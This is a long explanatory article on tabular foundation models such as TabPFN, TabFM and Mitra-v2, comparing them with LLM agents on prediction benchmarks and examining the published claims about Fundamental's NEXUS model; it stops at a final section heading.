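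*Tabular Foundation Models in Financial Predictions* (Huang, 2026) directly compares an LLM with a specialised model at forecasting changes in companies' earnings for the following year. TabFM, Google's tabular foundation model, was more accurate than a fine-tuned LLM and several tree-based methods, and it needed less computing power than the LLM. Huang also raises a concern similar to the problem of memorised datasets: an LLM may already have read what happened to a company, whereas TabFM's developers trained it on artificial tables. Huang stresses that the study covers a single forecasting task.

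### Language models that write code

A stronger objection to Fundamental's argument is that an LLM doesn't have to make the predictions itself. If it can run code, it can write a short script that trains LightGBM on the customer table, test the predictions on customers left out of the training, and improve the script. An LLM that uses tools and acts on the results is called an agent. The script reads the file directly, so the table doesn't have to fit in the context window, and LightGBM treats 2.3 as a number.

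Garnelo and Czarnecki excluded tools, which makes sense because they wanted to study the LLM and not the software around it. But a company deciding whether to pay for NEXUS would presumably let its LLM run code.

Even modest LLMs can do this kind of work. *TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) tested ten open-weight LLMs on four Kaggle competitions, all of which began after the LLMs' pretraining data ended. The agents had 4, 10 or 20 minutes and no internet access. One task was to predict which customers would leave a bank. It was scored by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random leaver above a random stayer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best typical result was 0.927 with 4 minutes and 0.928 with 20. Running the full set of tasks cost around $10.

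Reliability was more of a problem. On the same bank task, one LLM scored only 0.813 when given 20 minutes. In a competition to forecast shop visitor numbers, another had a typical error of 0.108, compared with 0.065 for the best, and its results varied widely between runs. Pinchuk compared the agents only with one another, so the study doesn't show how they rank against a specialist or a specialised model.

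Kaggle also supplies a prepared table and a clear question, which companies often lack. *TopBench* (2026) gives agents requests that only imply a prediction, so the agents first have to work out what to predict. Even when they had the target and a description of the features, calling a standard prediction program wasn't enough. Better results required choosing columns, handling missing values and picking a suitable method for each table. Fundamental says NEXUS removes much the same work.

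Fu and colleagues provide the most useful comparison. They gave an agent running on Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash six hours on each of the 51 datasets in TabArena, a public benchmark. This "free agent" could use any method except TabFM. It chose boosted trees in 45 of its 51 final programs, mostly LightGBM and CatBoost, and never XGBoost. Results are in Elo points, the chess rating scale, where a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one. The last column converts each rating into the implied chance of beating the free agent on a dataset.

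| Method | Elo | Chance of beating the free agent |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, tuned | 1360 | 35% |
| LightGBM, tuned | 1420 | 43% |
| Agent free to use any other method | 1469 | – |
| AutoGluon 1.3, which combines many models automatically | 1490 | 53% |
| TabFM alone | 1785 | 86% |
| Agent preparing data for TabFM | 1980 | 95% |

The agent slightly outperformed a well-tuned boosted-tree program and roughly matched an older automatic tool that doesn't use an LLM. TabFM alone was more than 300 points ahead of the agent. The comparison comes from TabFM's developers, who didn't give the same freedom to Claude Opus 5, which they used in other parts of the study. A stronger LLM might narrow the gap.

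The result in the table's last row is less certain. TabArena divides each dataset into training and test rows in several ways, but the agent searched using only the first division. The researchers then reused its code for the others, where some of the test rows had been available during the search. On the first division, the agent with TabFM scored 1792 and TabFM alone scored 1790, so the gain almost disappears. A different agent, running on Claude Opus 5, still gained about 160 points there. Ratings from one division have margins of error of well over 100 points either way. TabFM's lead over LightGBM is much more certain, because it is nearly 400 points on that division.

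Where agents did improve TabFM, much of the benefit came from using what the columns mean. TabFM doesn't use column names, but an LLM can use them to write formulas. On a dataset of aircraft wing noise, agents added standard quantities from acoustics and cut the error by 15% to 17%. Errors fell by an average of 7% to 8% across the 17 datasets whose names or descriptions referred to real-world quantities, compared with 2% to 3% where agents could use only statistical features. LLM fees for all five agents in the study totaled about $17,600, or roughly $69 per dataset for each agent.

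*Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (2026) uses LLMs in a similar supporting role. An agent writes alternative versions of a prediction model's parts, and an ordinary tuning program chooses among them for each dataset. The paper reports tests on 45 datasets and concludes that agents complement specialised models instead of replacing them. Garnelo and Czarnecki's white paper had also suggested that an LLM could be part of a larger prediction system.

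Fraenkel compared NEXUS with an army of data scientists who rebuild their work for every question, but an agent can now do much of that work for a few dollars, which weakens this part of Fundamental's pitch. The remaining argument for a specialised model is accuracy, and TabFM's lead is encouraging. None of these evaluations included NEXUS, so they don't show whether it has the same advantage.

A specialised model doesn't make the agent unnecessary either. In one of the Kaggle competitions that Fu and colleagues used, the task was to predict when a volcano would erupt. The main table held only identification numbers and eruption times, while the sensor readings were in thousands of separate files. TabFM couldn't produce a prediction until an agent wrote code to turn the readings into columns.

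## How a pretrained model predicts from a table it has never seen

Given a finished table, such as the six customers with known outcomes, a tabular foundation model returns a probability for customer 7 without growing any trees or changing its weights. Its developers have already trained it on a very large number of other tables. In each one, they hid the target values of some rows, had the network predict them from the remaining rows, and adjusted its weights to reduce the errors. They then fixed the weights. In the telephone company's table, customer 7 takes the place of a hidden row.

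The network's job is to estimate

p(y | x, D)

where D is the labelled table, x is the new row's features and y is its target. Here D is the six customers, x is 10 months and 4 tickets, and y is "left" or "stayed".

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, describe what an ideal estimate would be. Suppose some mechanism t produced the table, and a prior p(t) gives the probability of each mechanism before anyone has looked at the data. Then

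p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, t) p(t | D) dt

The prediction is an average over all mechanisms, and each one counts in proportion to how plausible the table makes it.

Suppose the only possible mechanisms are the months rule and the tickets rule from the customer example, with cuts at 10.5 months and 2.5 tickets. Both are equally likely in advance, and each is right for 90% of customers. For a new customer with 10 months and no tickets, the months rule predicts leaving and the tickets rule predicts staying. Without customer 3, the table fits both rules equally well, so the new customer has a 50% chance of leaving. Customer 3 fits only the tickets rule, so adding that row raises the probability of the tickets rule from 50% to 90%. The new customer's chance of leaving drops to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%.

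A realistic prior contains endlessly many mechanisms, and in most cases nobody can solve the integral exactly. Older methods approximate it afresh for every table, often slowly. Müller and colleagues instead draw a table from the prior, hold out some rows, and change the weights θ to reduce the loss

L(θ) = E[−log q_θ(y | x, D)]

where q_θ is the network's estimate and E is the average over tables from the prior. If a held-out customer left and the network had given that outcome a probability of 0.8, the penalty is 0.22. At 0.1 it is 2.30. Training repeats this for a huge number of tables.

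Müller and colleagues prove that this loss is lowest when the network's output equals the ideal prediction, provided the network is flexible enough to represent it. They also tested the method on Gaussian processes, for which the exact answer is known, and the network's curves were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. But the proof applies to tables drawn from the prior. A company's table may come from a mechanism that the prior makes very unlikely or leaves out, so the accuracy of the predictions depends heavily on which tables the developers train on.

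### From neural processes to TabPFN

The idea of training one network on many small prediction problems is older than this work. Garnelo, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2018), in *Conditional Neural Processes*, proposed a simple version with three steps:

r_i = h(x_i, y_i)

r = (r_1 + … + r_n) / n

φ = g(x, r)

The encoder h is a neural network that turns each labelled row into a list of numbers, 128 of them in one experiment. The model then averages these lists. The decoder g, another neural network, combines the average with the new row's features. Its output φ gives the probability of each class or, for a numerical target, a mean and a variance. The order of the labelled rows doesn't affect the prediction, because it doesn't affect the average. Computation grows only in proportion to the number of labelled rows plus the number of new ones.

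The drawback is that every new row gets the same summary of the table. Even if customer 7 resembles customer 2, the decoder can't go back to customer 2's row. Garnelo and colleagues saw this effect when they trained a model to fill in images of handwritten digits. Even when given every pixel, the model couldn't reproduce the image perfectly, because everything had to pass through the summary.

Müller and colleagues used a transformer, in which attention lets each new row draw on some known rows more than others. They call the result a prior-data fitted network. They cite neural processes as related work and say that their contribution, apart from the architecture, is to draw artificial problems from an explicit prior so that the network learns to do Bayesian inference.

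Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *TabPFN*, built the first such network designed for ordinary tables. It had 12 layers, and training it on about 9.2 million artificial tables took 20 hours on one machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs). It could classify rows in under a second, but only in tables with no missing values and at most 1,000 training rows, 100 numerical columns and ten classes. The same group's 2025 paper, cited earlier, presented the second version.

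Marta Garnelo, Fundamental's chief science officer, was the first author of the 2018 paper. *FlexTab* (Polewczyk, Schambach and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at SAP, traces in-context prediction on tables to neural processes and prior-data fitted networks. Fundamental therefore employs one of the approach's originators, but that doesn't establish that NEXUS uses it.

### Making artificial tables

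Most developers generate their training tables with structural causal models. Such a model is a set of variables connected by arrows from causes to effects, in which each variable gets its value from

z_i = f_i(parents of z_i, ε_i)

The parents are the variable's direct causes, f_i is some function, and ε_i is random noise.

A generator can build a table of customers from three variables: line faults, support tickets and dissatisfaction. Faults are pure noise, tickets are twice the faults plus noise, and dissatisfaction is the faults squared, plus noise. If a customer's three noise values are 1.5, 0.2 and −0.3, the faults are 1.5, the tickets 3.2 and the dissatisfaction 1.95. Another customer, with noise of 0.5, −0.1 and 0.2, has 0.9 tickets and a dissatisfaction of 0.45. Customers leave if their dissatisfaction is above 1, so the first leaves and the second stays. The generator can then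 leave out the faults column. Tickets still predict who leaves, although they don't cause it, and a network trained on many such tables has to learn to use indirect evidence.

The real generator randomizes everything in this example, including the arrows, the functions, the columns to keep and the target. The target can be a cause or an effect of the features. Hollmann and colleagues made simple graphs more likely than complicated ones, on the principle that simpler explanations are preferable. To make the target a class, they drew random boundaries and then shuffled the labels. Half of their tables came instead from neural networks with random weights.

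Causal models produce the training tables, but the trained network makes ordinary predictions. Hollmann and colleagues say explicitly that TabPFN does no causal reasoning. If the telephone company in the example above closed its support line, there would be fewer tickets and the predicted risk would fall, but the company wouldn't keep any more customers.

### Attention on the six customers

A small calculation shows what attention contributes. Dividing the months by 10 puts them on a similar scale to the tickets. Customer 7 becomes the point (1.0, 4) and customer 2 the point (0.3, 4), so the squared distance d² between them is 0.7² + 0² = 0.49. Each known customer gets the weight exp(−d²/2), which is 1 for an identical customer and approaches 0 as the distance grows.

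| Known customer | Outcome | d² | Weight | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | 1.64 | 0.440 | 24.1% |
| 2 | left | 0.49 | 0.783 | 42.8% |
| 3 | left | 1.04 | 0.595 | 32.5% |
| 4 | stayed | 9.64 | 0.008 | 0.4% |
| 5 | stayed | 17.96 | 0.000 | 0.0% |
| 6 | stayed | 13.00 | 0.002 | 0.1% |

The leavers' weights add up to 1.818 out of 1.827, so the probability that customer 7 leaves is about 0.99.

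This is an illustration of attention, not NEXUS's algorithm, but the last step of TabPFN-3, the 2026 version of TabPFN, has a similar form. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a technical report by Prior Labs, the company that develops TabPFN, gives the probability of each class as a weighted average of the known labels. The weights are proportional to exp(q·k/√m), where q and k are lists of m numbers that the network has computed for the new row and a known row. Expanding −d²/2 gives q·k minus two terms, one for the length of q and one for the length of k. The term for q is the same for every known row and cancels out, so the two formulas differ only in the scaling and the term for the length of k.

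The illustration doesn't show how to find good values of q and k. Dividing the months by 10 was an arbitrary choice that made one ticket count as much as ten months. It gives the new customer with 10 months and no tickets a 1% chance of leaving, while dividing by 2 gives a 97% chance. Pretraining teaches the network to work out from the table itself which differences matter, and most of its layers serve this purpose.

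Attention in real models is also more spread out. Cannistraci and Vogt (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, measured it on a scale where 100% means equal weight on all known rows. Tabular models averaged 81% to 95%, compared with 61% for the weights in the table above. A single attention step in these models is therefore closer to averaging all the known rows than to looking up a few similar customers.

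### Attention across rows and columns

The first version of TabPFN combined each row into a single token at the start. The second made each cell a token and alternated between two kinds of attention. One lets a cell exchange information with the other cells in its column, which can show that 4 tickets is high for this company. The other lets it exchange information with the rest of its row, which can show that 4 is a lot for someone who joined recently.

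Cell tokens improve predictions but require a lot of computation for large tables. For 16,384 rows and 100 columns, comparing every cell with every other would take about 2.7 trillion comparisons. Alternating attention needs about 27 billion to compare the rows within each column, and far fewer to compare the columns within each row. Recent models reduce the number of row comparisons with inducing points, a fixed number of learned summaries. Information passes from each column's cells to the summaries and then back to the cells. With 256 summaries, each of these two passes takes 0.4 billion comparisons.

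TabPFN-3 uses 128 inducing points per column in its first stage. The second stage compresses each row into one list of numbers, a step Prior Labs credits to TabICL, a model from another research group. The third stage applies attention between whole rows, as the first TabPFN did. New rows can attend to the labelled rows but not to one another, so the prediction for one customer doesn't depend on which other customers are in the same request.

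Google's TabFM, which far outperformed the agents in the tests described earlier, has a similar structure but alternates between column and row attention twice before compressing the rows. *TabFM* (Kong, Ilan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model turns each number into sines and cosines at 32 learned frequencies, which makes small differences easier to detect.

Amazon's Mitra-v2 keeps separate tokens for the cells through all 12 of its layers. In *Mitra-v2 Technical Report*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the first Mitra's training method and tables without doubling the model's depth or width. The tables now have up to 5,120 labelled rows instead of 512, and up to 50 columns instead of 16.

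| | TabPFN-3 | TabFM | Mitra-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 53m (classes), 58m (numbers) | 409m | 76m (classes), 77m (numbers) |
| Training data | Artificial, over 8 trillion tokens | Artificial, hundreds of millions of tables | Artificial, about 29m tables (classes), 35m (numbers) |
| Table size | Tested to 1m rows with 200 columns | Trained to 16,384 rows, 100 columns | Trained to 5,120 labelled rows, 50 columns |
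| Rows compressed before the main prediction stage? | Yes | Yes | No |

Sources disagree about TabFM's size. Tao and colleagues put it at 1.6 billion weights and say Mitra-v2 is 5% as large. Cannistraci and Vogt report removing up to 1.5 billion weights by shortening the models they tested, which also suggests that TabFM is very large. Kong and colleagues say their figures are for a "400M checkpoint", so Google has probably produced more than one version. Mitra-v2 would be about 19% as large as the 400M version.

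The generators differ too. TabPFN-3's generator produces tables with drift over time, spatial patterns and new rows outside the range of the training rows. Mitra-v2's generator draws 70% of its tables from two kinds of causal model and 30% from randomly built decision trees and collections of trees. The first version of Mitra trained on 45 million artificial tables, and *Mitra* (2025) found that the tree-based sources added variety. However, Tao and colleagues tried other proportions for Mitra-v2 and saw little change in accuracy.

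All three models can predict numbers as well as classes. To predict next year's spending, Mitra-v2 divides the range of possible amounts into 1,000 bins, gives each bin a probability and reports the mean of that distribution. This turns regression into classification, as Müller and colleagues did in 2021.

In practice, a prediction usually takes more than a single run of a fixed network. By default, TabPFN-3 averages the predictions from eight runs, each on a differently shuffled and rescaled copy of the table. Mitra-v2 by default fine-tunes eight copies of its network on the user's table, which changes their weights and makes it much slower than models that only make a forward pass.

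Shuffling helps because some of these models are sensitive to the order of the table. Mitra-v2's output doesn't depend on the order of rows or columns. TabFM's output doesn't depend on row order, but it can change when two columns swap places, because the model combines each column with certain neighbours and encodes the columns' relative positions. An extended version of TabFM averages 32 runs, each with the columns in a different order.

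### Artificial and real training tables

In *Introducing TabFM*, Google's blog post on the model, Kong and Das (2026) attribute the reliance on artificial data to a shortage of real tables. Companies keep their large tables private, and the public ones are too few and too small. A generator can produce tables of any size. Training on generated tables also makes a model much less likely to have memorised the answers to a benchmark, as Claude had for several well-known datasets.

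The columns of artificial tables, though, have no real names and their entries refer to nothing, so a model can't learn from them that "cancelled direct debit" is a bad sign. Kong and colleagues list free text among TabFM's limits and suggest adding real tables to the training data.

Polewczyk and colleagues trained SAP's FlexTab on about 300,000 real tables from public sources. At each step they picked 1,000 rows from a table, chose a column at random as the target, and hid its values in 50 to 900 of the rows, so a single table can supply many different tasks. Training took about a week on eight GPUs.

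On CARTE, a collection of tables with many text entries, FlexTab classified 77.3% of cases correctly, compared with 70.7% for TabPFN-2.6, which was trained on artificial tables. On a shortened version of the more numerical TabArena, TabPFN-2.6 led by 88.7% to 87.1%. The training data could explain this pattern, but so could FlexTab's components for handling the meaning of text, which TabPFN-2.6 lacks. Separating the two effects would require training the same network on each model's data, a test that Polewczyk and colleagues don't report.

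### Long tables, wide tables and short ones

Attention between rows compares every labelled row with every other, so doubling the number of rows quadruples the comparisons. TabPFN-3 takes about 107 seconds to make one pass over a million rows on an H100, a high-end NVIDIA GPU. At the same rate of growth, a company table with 10 million rows would take about three hours per pass, and the model makes eight passes by default. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), Prior Labs' report on the next version, confirms that time grows with the square of the number of rows beyond 128,000. The new model takes up to twice as long as TabPFN-3 on large tables.

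Memory is easier to save. *Chunked TabPFN* (2025) processes the rows in blocks and keeps running totals, which gives exactly the same answer without holding all the comparisons in memory at once. In the six-customer example, the program could process customers 1 to 3 first and store 1.818 as both the leavers' weight and the total weight. Adding customers 4 to 6 would leave the leavers' weight at 1.818 and raise the total to 1.827. This method let the second TabPFN use all the rows of 15 datasets that had been too long for it.

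TabPFN-3 also works in blocks, and it can store the results of processing the labelled rows. For a million rows, the stored results take up 7 GiB per pass. Predictions that reuse them take between 0.1 and 3 milliseconds per row in batches of 100, which is fast enough for checking card payments. But when the labelled table changes, the model has to repeat the slow step of processing it.

Columns cause a different problem because TabPFN-3 compresses each row to a fixed length before it compares rows. Prior Labs acknowledges that this can lose information when a table is both long and wide. It reports good results with 200 columns at a million rows, 2,000 columns at 100,000 rows, and 20,000 columns at only 1,000 rows. Above 100,000 rows, the program trains a small tree-based model on a sample to choose which columns to give to the network. Mitra-v2 similarly cuts very wide tables to 256 columns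 or combinations of columns. The largest tables therefore still go through a form of automatic feature selection before they reach the pretrained model.

With very few labelled rows, the prediction depends mostly on the prior. Garnelo and colleagues gave their digit model a single uninformative pixel, and it returned the average of all the digits in its training data. That is reasonable given so little data, but a company could mistake such a prediction for a finding about its own customers. The weighted average, by contrast, relies entirely on the rows it has. If the table contained only customer 2, it would predict that every other customer leaves with probability 1, however different they were. The training loss penalizes such overconfidence heavily, and Hollmann and colleagues found that TabPFN's uncertainty on simple test patterns grew with distance from the known points.

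A long table can also be poor context if the new rows differ from it, for example when a firm predicts next year's cancellations or enters a new country. Prior Labs reports that carefully tuned ordinary neural networks still do better than TabPFN-3.5 on data split by time or by group, though part of the gap comes from the size of those datasets.

### A test of self-consistency

If these models approximate Bayesian inference, their predictions for related questions should be consistent with each other. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?* (Klötergens, Yalavarthi and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two ways.

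Suppose the firm doesn't know how many tickets customer 7 has filed. It can delete the tickets column and predict from the months alone. Or it can have the model predict the probability of each ticket count, predict leaving for each count, and take the weighted average. In symbols, with a for leaving and b for tickets, the first test requires

p(a | x) = Σ_b p(a | b, x) p(b | x)

To pass the second test, a model must give the same joint probabilities of a and b whether it predicts tickets first and then leaving, or the other way round. Any model that does this also passes the first test.

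Klötergens and colleagues tested six models on ten classification datasets and four of those models on seven regression datasets. They measured disagreement by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two predictions give to the same event. Every model failed both tests on every dataset it was tested on.

In classification, the average disagreement was often small. For TabPFN-3 on a wine dataset, predictions of quality with and without the detour through colour differed by 0.02 on average, but by 0.66 for the worst bottle. Disagreements were generally larger in regression. TabFM was the most consistent classifier, with the smallest average gap on five of ten datasets in the first test and eight of ten in the second. Across models, accuracy was not strongly related to consistency. TabDPT was among the less consistent models, although it trains on real tables and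 predicts each column from the others, which might have been expected to help on the second test.

A direct practical consequence of the study is that filling in a missing value and deleting its column can give different predictions. The study is weaker evidence that the models are bad at Bayesian inference, because the two sides of each equation use different columns of the labelled table, and even an ideal Bayesian method can change its answer when it gets more data. Klötergens and colleagues acknowledge that the classical test would hold the labelled table fixed, which current models don't allow. They prove that a disagreement sets a minimum for the models' error compared with the true probabilities. *On the Conditioning Consistency Gap in Conditional Neural Processes* (2026) examines a related problem in Garnelo's earlier design, where adding a labelled point to the input doesn't have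 quite the effect that probability theory requires.

### How many layers the models need

TabPFN-3 and TabFM each have 24 layers in their final stage. Cannistraci and Vogt tested whether all of this depth is necessary, using eight models and 171 classification datasets. They took a run of consecutive layers and replaced it with one linear formula,

H_out ≈ H_in W + b

where H_in and H_out are the numbers entering and leaving the run. They fitted W and b on at most 500 rows of each dataset, without using the labels of the rows to predict, and chose the run whose removal changed the model's probabilities least.

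Replacing half the layers with a linear formula lowered the median AUC by at most 0.002 in any model. With only one layer left, TabPFN-3 performed almost as well as before, and most of the others lost 0.015 to 0.026 on average. The second TabPFN, which keeps separate tokens for cells, lost 0.101. Deleting the layers without replacing them left most models no better than chance. So the layers do change the numbers passing through them, but for most tables a linear formula can imitate the change.

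Among the exceptions, losses grew with the size of the dataset. The largest loss, an average of 0.128 across six models, was on an artificial puzzle whose answer is a logical rule about the columns. Applying such a rule takes several steps of calculation, which a linear formula can't perform.

Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Depth Help?*, tracked individual predictions through TabPFN-3's 24 layers on 272 datasets. For 72.2% of rows, the predicted class stopped changing by the tenth layer. Another 15.8% temporarily switched away from their final class, and most of the rest reached it only in the middle or late layers. Rows near the boundary between classes gained the most from the later layers. Firms most need good predictions for these rows, since almost any method would get the obvious cases right.

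Accuracy on 72 of the datasets rose from 82.2% after the third layer to 85.6% after the last, even though Gong and colleagues fitted a separate output step to each layer. Cannistraci and Vogt found only tiny losses with one layer, but they fitted their formula to the output of the later layers, so the shortened model still benefits from what those layers computed on a sample of rows. The full model has to run at least once on each new table, unless the firm reuses a formula from a similar one. The shortened model saves time and memory once the formula is in place. On a set of hospital records, TabPFN-3 with one layer answered stored queries 2.4 times faster and used about a sixth of the memory, with a loss of 0.009 in AUC.

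## What is known about the design of NEXUS

Fundamental doesn't appear to have published a technical report for NEXUS or a model card, which is a short document listing a model's training data, intended uses and test results. The closest substitute is a 2025 white paper by Marta Garnelo and Wojtek Czarnecki. Their August 2026 paper on language models cites it for NEXUS, but the white paper doesn't mention NEXUS or describe a specific network. Most other statements about the design come from launch publicity, investors, AWS and one competitor.

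VentureBeat reports that Fundamental and Amazon encrypt both the architecture and the weights of NEXUS when they install it in a customer's own environment. Customers therefore can't answer the open questions by inspecting the model, but they can easily check several of the claims by testing how it behaves.

### The design goals in the white paper

Garnelo and Czarnecki describe a "universal predictor", a single model for any table, which would ideally use the labelled rows, general knowledge of the world, and facts about the particular organisation. In their example, a model using general knowledge would read "Kraków" and "Madrid" in a column as European cities, but inside one company they might be meeting rooms.

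The argument for pretraining is that it lowers sample complexity, the number of labelled rows a method needs to reach a given accuracy. A standard result of the kind they cite puts this number at about

n = [ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)] / ε

where P is the probability that the model gives to the correct rule before seeing the table, ε is the error rate the user will accept, and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. With ε and δ both at 5%, a rule with a prior probability of one in a million needs about 336 rows. If pretraining raises that probability to one in a thousand, 198 rows are enough. Pretraining on unsuitable tables could have the opposite effect, so the origin of NEXUS's training data matters a good deal.

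Knowledge of the world should help because related words often have similar effects. Garnelo and Czarnecki take a table with ten text columns, each with 35 possible values. A method that treats the values as unrelated has to deal with 35^10 combinations, or about 2.8 × 10^15. If the model places related values close together, their formula gives 20^10 instead. They calculate this as 2 × 10^10 and conclude that the model could need over 100,000 times fewer examples. But 20^10 is about 10^13, so their formula actually gives a reduction of roughly 270 times. Both totals are theoretical bounds, far larger than the number of records any company has, and neither comes from tests of NEXUS.

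Facts about the organisation are harder to supply, because a developer can't know them in advance. Garnelo and Czarnecki say the model has to take them in when it makes a prediction. This complicates a claim SiliconANGLE reported at launch, that NEXUS can work out by itself whether "Yosemite" is a park or a conference room. It might manage this if other columns, such as booking time and number of seats, indicated the answer, but it would have to guess from the word alone.

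### Transformer or not

Sources disagree on whether NEXUS is a transformer. SiliconANGLE, citing the technology news site TechCrunch, says it isn't. Fundamental reportedly rejected that design partly because of the tokenizer, the component that cuts the input into tokens. On the same day, Oak HC/FT wrote that Fundamental had created "a transformer architecture specifically for numerical and relational data". The launch announcement, which Amazon (2026) also carried, doesn't mention transformers.

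Kumo, which sells a competing model, lists NEXUS as "non-transformer (proprietary)" in its market survey *Foundation Models for Structured Enterprise Data* (2026). The survey gives no source and wrongly describes the whole $255 million as a Series A, so it may only be repeating press coverage.

TechCrunch's version includes a reason for the choice, which suggests that it came from Fundamental. Oak led the investment and presumably examined the technology, but investors don't always choose technical terms carefully when announcing a deal.

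The reason doesn't rule out a transformer. Attention works on lists of numbers, however the developer produces them. TabPFN-3, TabFM and Mitra-v2 all use attention, and none of them processes 2.3 as a string of characters. Fundamental could have dropped the text tokenizer and kept attention, then told a reporter that NEXUS isn't built like an LLM and an investor that it is a transformer for tables. This is probably the simplest explanation of the conflict between the two descriptions.

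NEXUS could also be something other than a transformer. Garnelo's 2018 neural process has no attention step, and the white paper uses neural processes as its framework for the whole field. But the paper also lists making transformer-based models insensitive to order as one of the field's two main priorities in architecture. Headline counts Gaël Varoquaux, who co-wrote the transformer TabICL, among Fundamental's technical core, so the company has experts in both designs.

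NEXUS accepts dates and free text as well as numbers and categories, according to AWS's June 2026 blog post *Fundamental’s Large Tabular Model NEXUS is now available on Amazon SageMaker JumpStart*. The white paper suggests that a tabular model might include an LLM for its knowledge of the world. If NEXUS does, part of it is almost certainly a transformer, even if its main network is not.

A diagram of the layers would settle the question. Without one, a customer could time the model on longer and longer tables. If doubling the length of a long table quadrupled the prediction time, the likely cause would be ordinary attention between rows. A smaller increase would be weak evidence against a transformer, because some transformers avoid that slowdown. *The state of Tabular Foundation Models (2026)* (2026) describes one of them, TabFlex, as handling millions of rows with a "linear" form of attention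 that requires less computation.

### Billions of tables and ten billion rows

Fundamental says it trained NEXUS on "billions of tabular datasets", and Oak and Headline repeat this. VentureBeat says the datasets were real, but later in the same article puts the total at a billion tables. AWS refers to billions of tables in one place and to "billions of real-world prediction tasks" in another. It also says the base model's pretraining covered more than 10 billion rows.

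Ten billion rows across one billion tables is ten rows each, barely more than the table of seven telephone customers.

| Number of separate tables | Average rows in each, if the total is 10 billion |
|---|---|
| 2 billion | 5 |
| 1 billion | 10 |
| 10 million | 1,000 |
| 300,000 (as many as SAP used for FlexTab) | about 33,000 |

Web pages contain huge numbers of ten-row tables, such as sports results and product specifications. Training on them would prepare a model poorly for the company tables in the white paper, which have 10 million rows.

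The figures are easier to reconcile if "tables" means prediction tasks. One table can supply many tasks, as it did when SAP's researchers trained FlexTab. For example, ten million tables of 1,000 rows each would contain 10 billion rows, and 100 tasks from each table would make a billion tasks. AWS's reference to prediction tasks supports this reading. If it is correct, Fundamental has far fewer separate tables than it implies in its publicity.

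The two figures might also describe different data. Perhaps the 10 billion rows are real, and artificial tables make up the rest of the billions of tables. Garnelo and Czarnecki had reasons to want both kinds. They write that models trained on artificial tables often beat those trained on real ones, but that generators can't produce meaningful text. However, a mixture would conflict with the word "real-world" in VentureBeat and AWS. The row count might instead apply only to the version that AWS offers. "Over 10 billion" is less likely to be just a cautious minimum, because a billion tables averaging 1,000 rows would have a trillion rows, 100 times that figure.

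Using real tables is reasonable in itself. *TabDPT* (2024) reports that real data can contain useful signal that artificial training tables don't easily capture, but it used only 123 real datasets. Garnelo and Czarnecki themselves write that suitable tables are hard to find, and Kong and Das make a similar point. A billion real tables would be more than 3,000 times FlexTab's collection, which raises the question of where Fundamental found them.

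Fundamental doesn't appear to have said where NEXUS's training data came from. According to AInauten, the company states that it doesn't train NEXUS on customer data, which rules out the most obvious private source. It hasn't said which public or licensed sources it used, how many tables remained after it removed duplicates, or what share was artificial. It also hasn't said whether the data includes the public datasets that researchers use for testing. If it does, NEXUS may have been trained on some of the answers, as Claude had been for the iris and breast cancer data.

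AWS also offers variants of NEXUS for finance, healthcare and manufacturing, but doesn't explain how they differ. Fundamental may have trained the base model further on tables from each industry.

### Repeatable predictions

AWS calls the architecture of NEXUS deterministic, meaning the same request always gets the same answer. An LLM normally picks each token partly at random, so a bank that asks it twice about the same loan applicant may get two different answers. With a deterministic model, the bank can reproduce a decision when the applicant complains or a regulator asks about it. Faults are also easier to trace, because a change in the output must come from a change in the data or the software.

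A repeatable prediction can still be wrong. A program that predicts "stayed" for everyone is repeatable, but it would be wrong for three of the six customers with known outcomes. Older methods are also repeatable. In the boosting example, customer 7 gets 0.875 every time the two finished trees are run. Building the trees can involve chance, for instance when XGBoost leaves out a random selection of columns, but a developer can fix the random choices in advance. Even an LLM becomes much more consistent if the user sets it to always choose the most probable token.

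AWS contrasts NEXUS with "probabilistic" LLMs, which is confusing because NEXUS also returns probabilities on request. A repeatable model's predictions can be just as uncertain as any other model's, but it gives the same probability, such as 75%, each time it runs on the same input.

The promise covers "each individual prediction", and AWS doesn't say what happens if a customer loads the same training rows twice. Methods that shuffle columns or fine-tune a network can give slightly different results after each setup unless their random choices are fixed. Predictions will also change for good reasons, when the customer adds rows or Fundamental releases a new version. Jeremy Fraenkel told VentureBeat that "our models keep improving". To reproduce a decision from last year, a bank would need the rows and the version of NEXUS it used then.

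### Column order and missing entries

AWS says NEXUS recognises that changing the order of columns doesn't change their meaning, and that this "differs from how transformers handle data". That is true of LLMs but not of all transformers. Attention adds up contributions from parts of the input, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. LLMs are sensitive to order because their developers add information about each token's position and let each token draw only on earlier ones. Amazon's Mitra-v2 uses attention, and its output stays the same when the columns are reordered. So order invariance isn't evidence that NEXUS doesn't use a transformer.

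A model has this property exactly only if it is built into the network's structure. Developers can approximate it by shuffling columns during training, or by averaging predictions over several column orders, as the extended version of TabFM does. A table with 20 columns has about 2.4 × 10^18 possible orders, so an average can include only a tiny fraction of them.

In late 2025, Garnelo and Czarnecki still listed invariance among the field's open questions. Fundamental may have solved it before the launch, but the public descriptions of NEXUS are too vague to tell. A customer could test this in minutes by swapping two columns and checking whether the predicted probabilities change.

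AWS also credits NEXUS with "autonomous data cleaning". Its only example is that the model can still predict when entries are missing. Fraenkel told VentureBeat that with missing or inconsistent data, an ordinary model "won't work". This is true of some methods, but when XGBoost needs a missing entry to split the data, it sends the row to a default side. In the two-tree example, suppose a new customer has filed four tickets and the months entry is blank. The prediction is 0.875 if the first tree's default is the side for newer customers, and 0.375 otherwise.

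XGBoost also makes predictions when entries are missing, so this ability alone shows little about a model's quality. Deleting some known entries and measuring how far the accuracy falls would be more informative. A missing entry can also be informative, for example if satisfaction scores are missing only for customers who never called. AWS doesn't explain whether NEXUS uses this information, fills in the missing entries or ignores them. It also doesn't claim that the model can correct wrong entries, which is a large part of what data scientists mean by cleaning.

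### A billion rows

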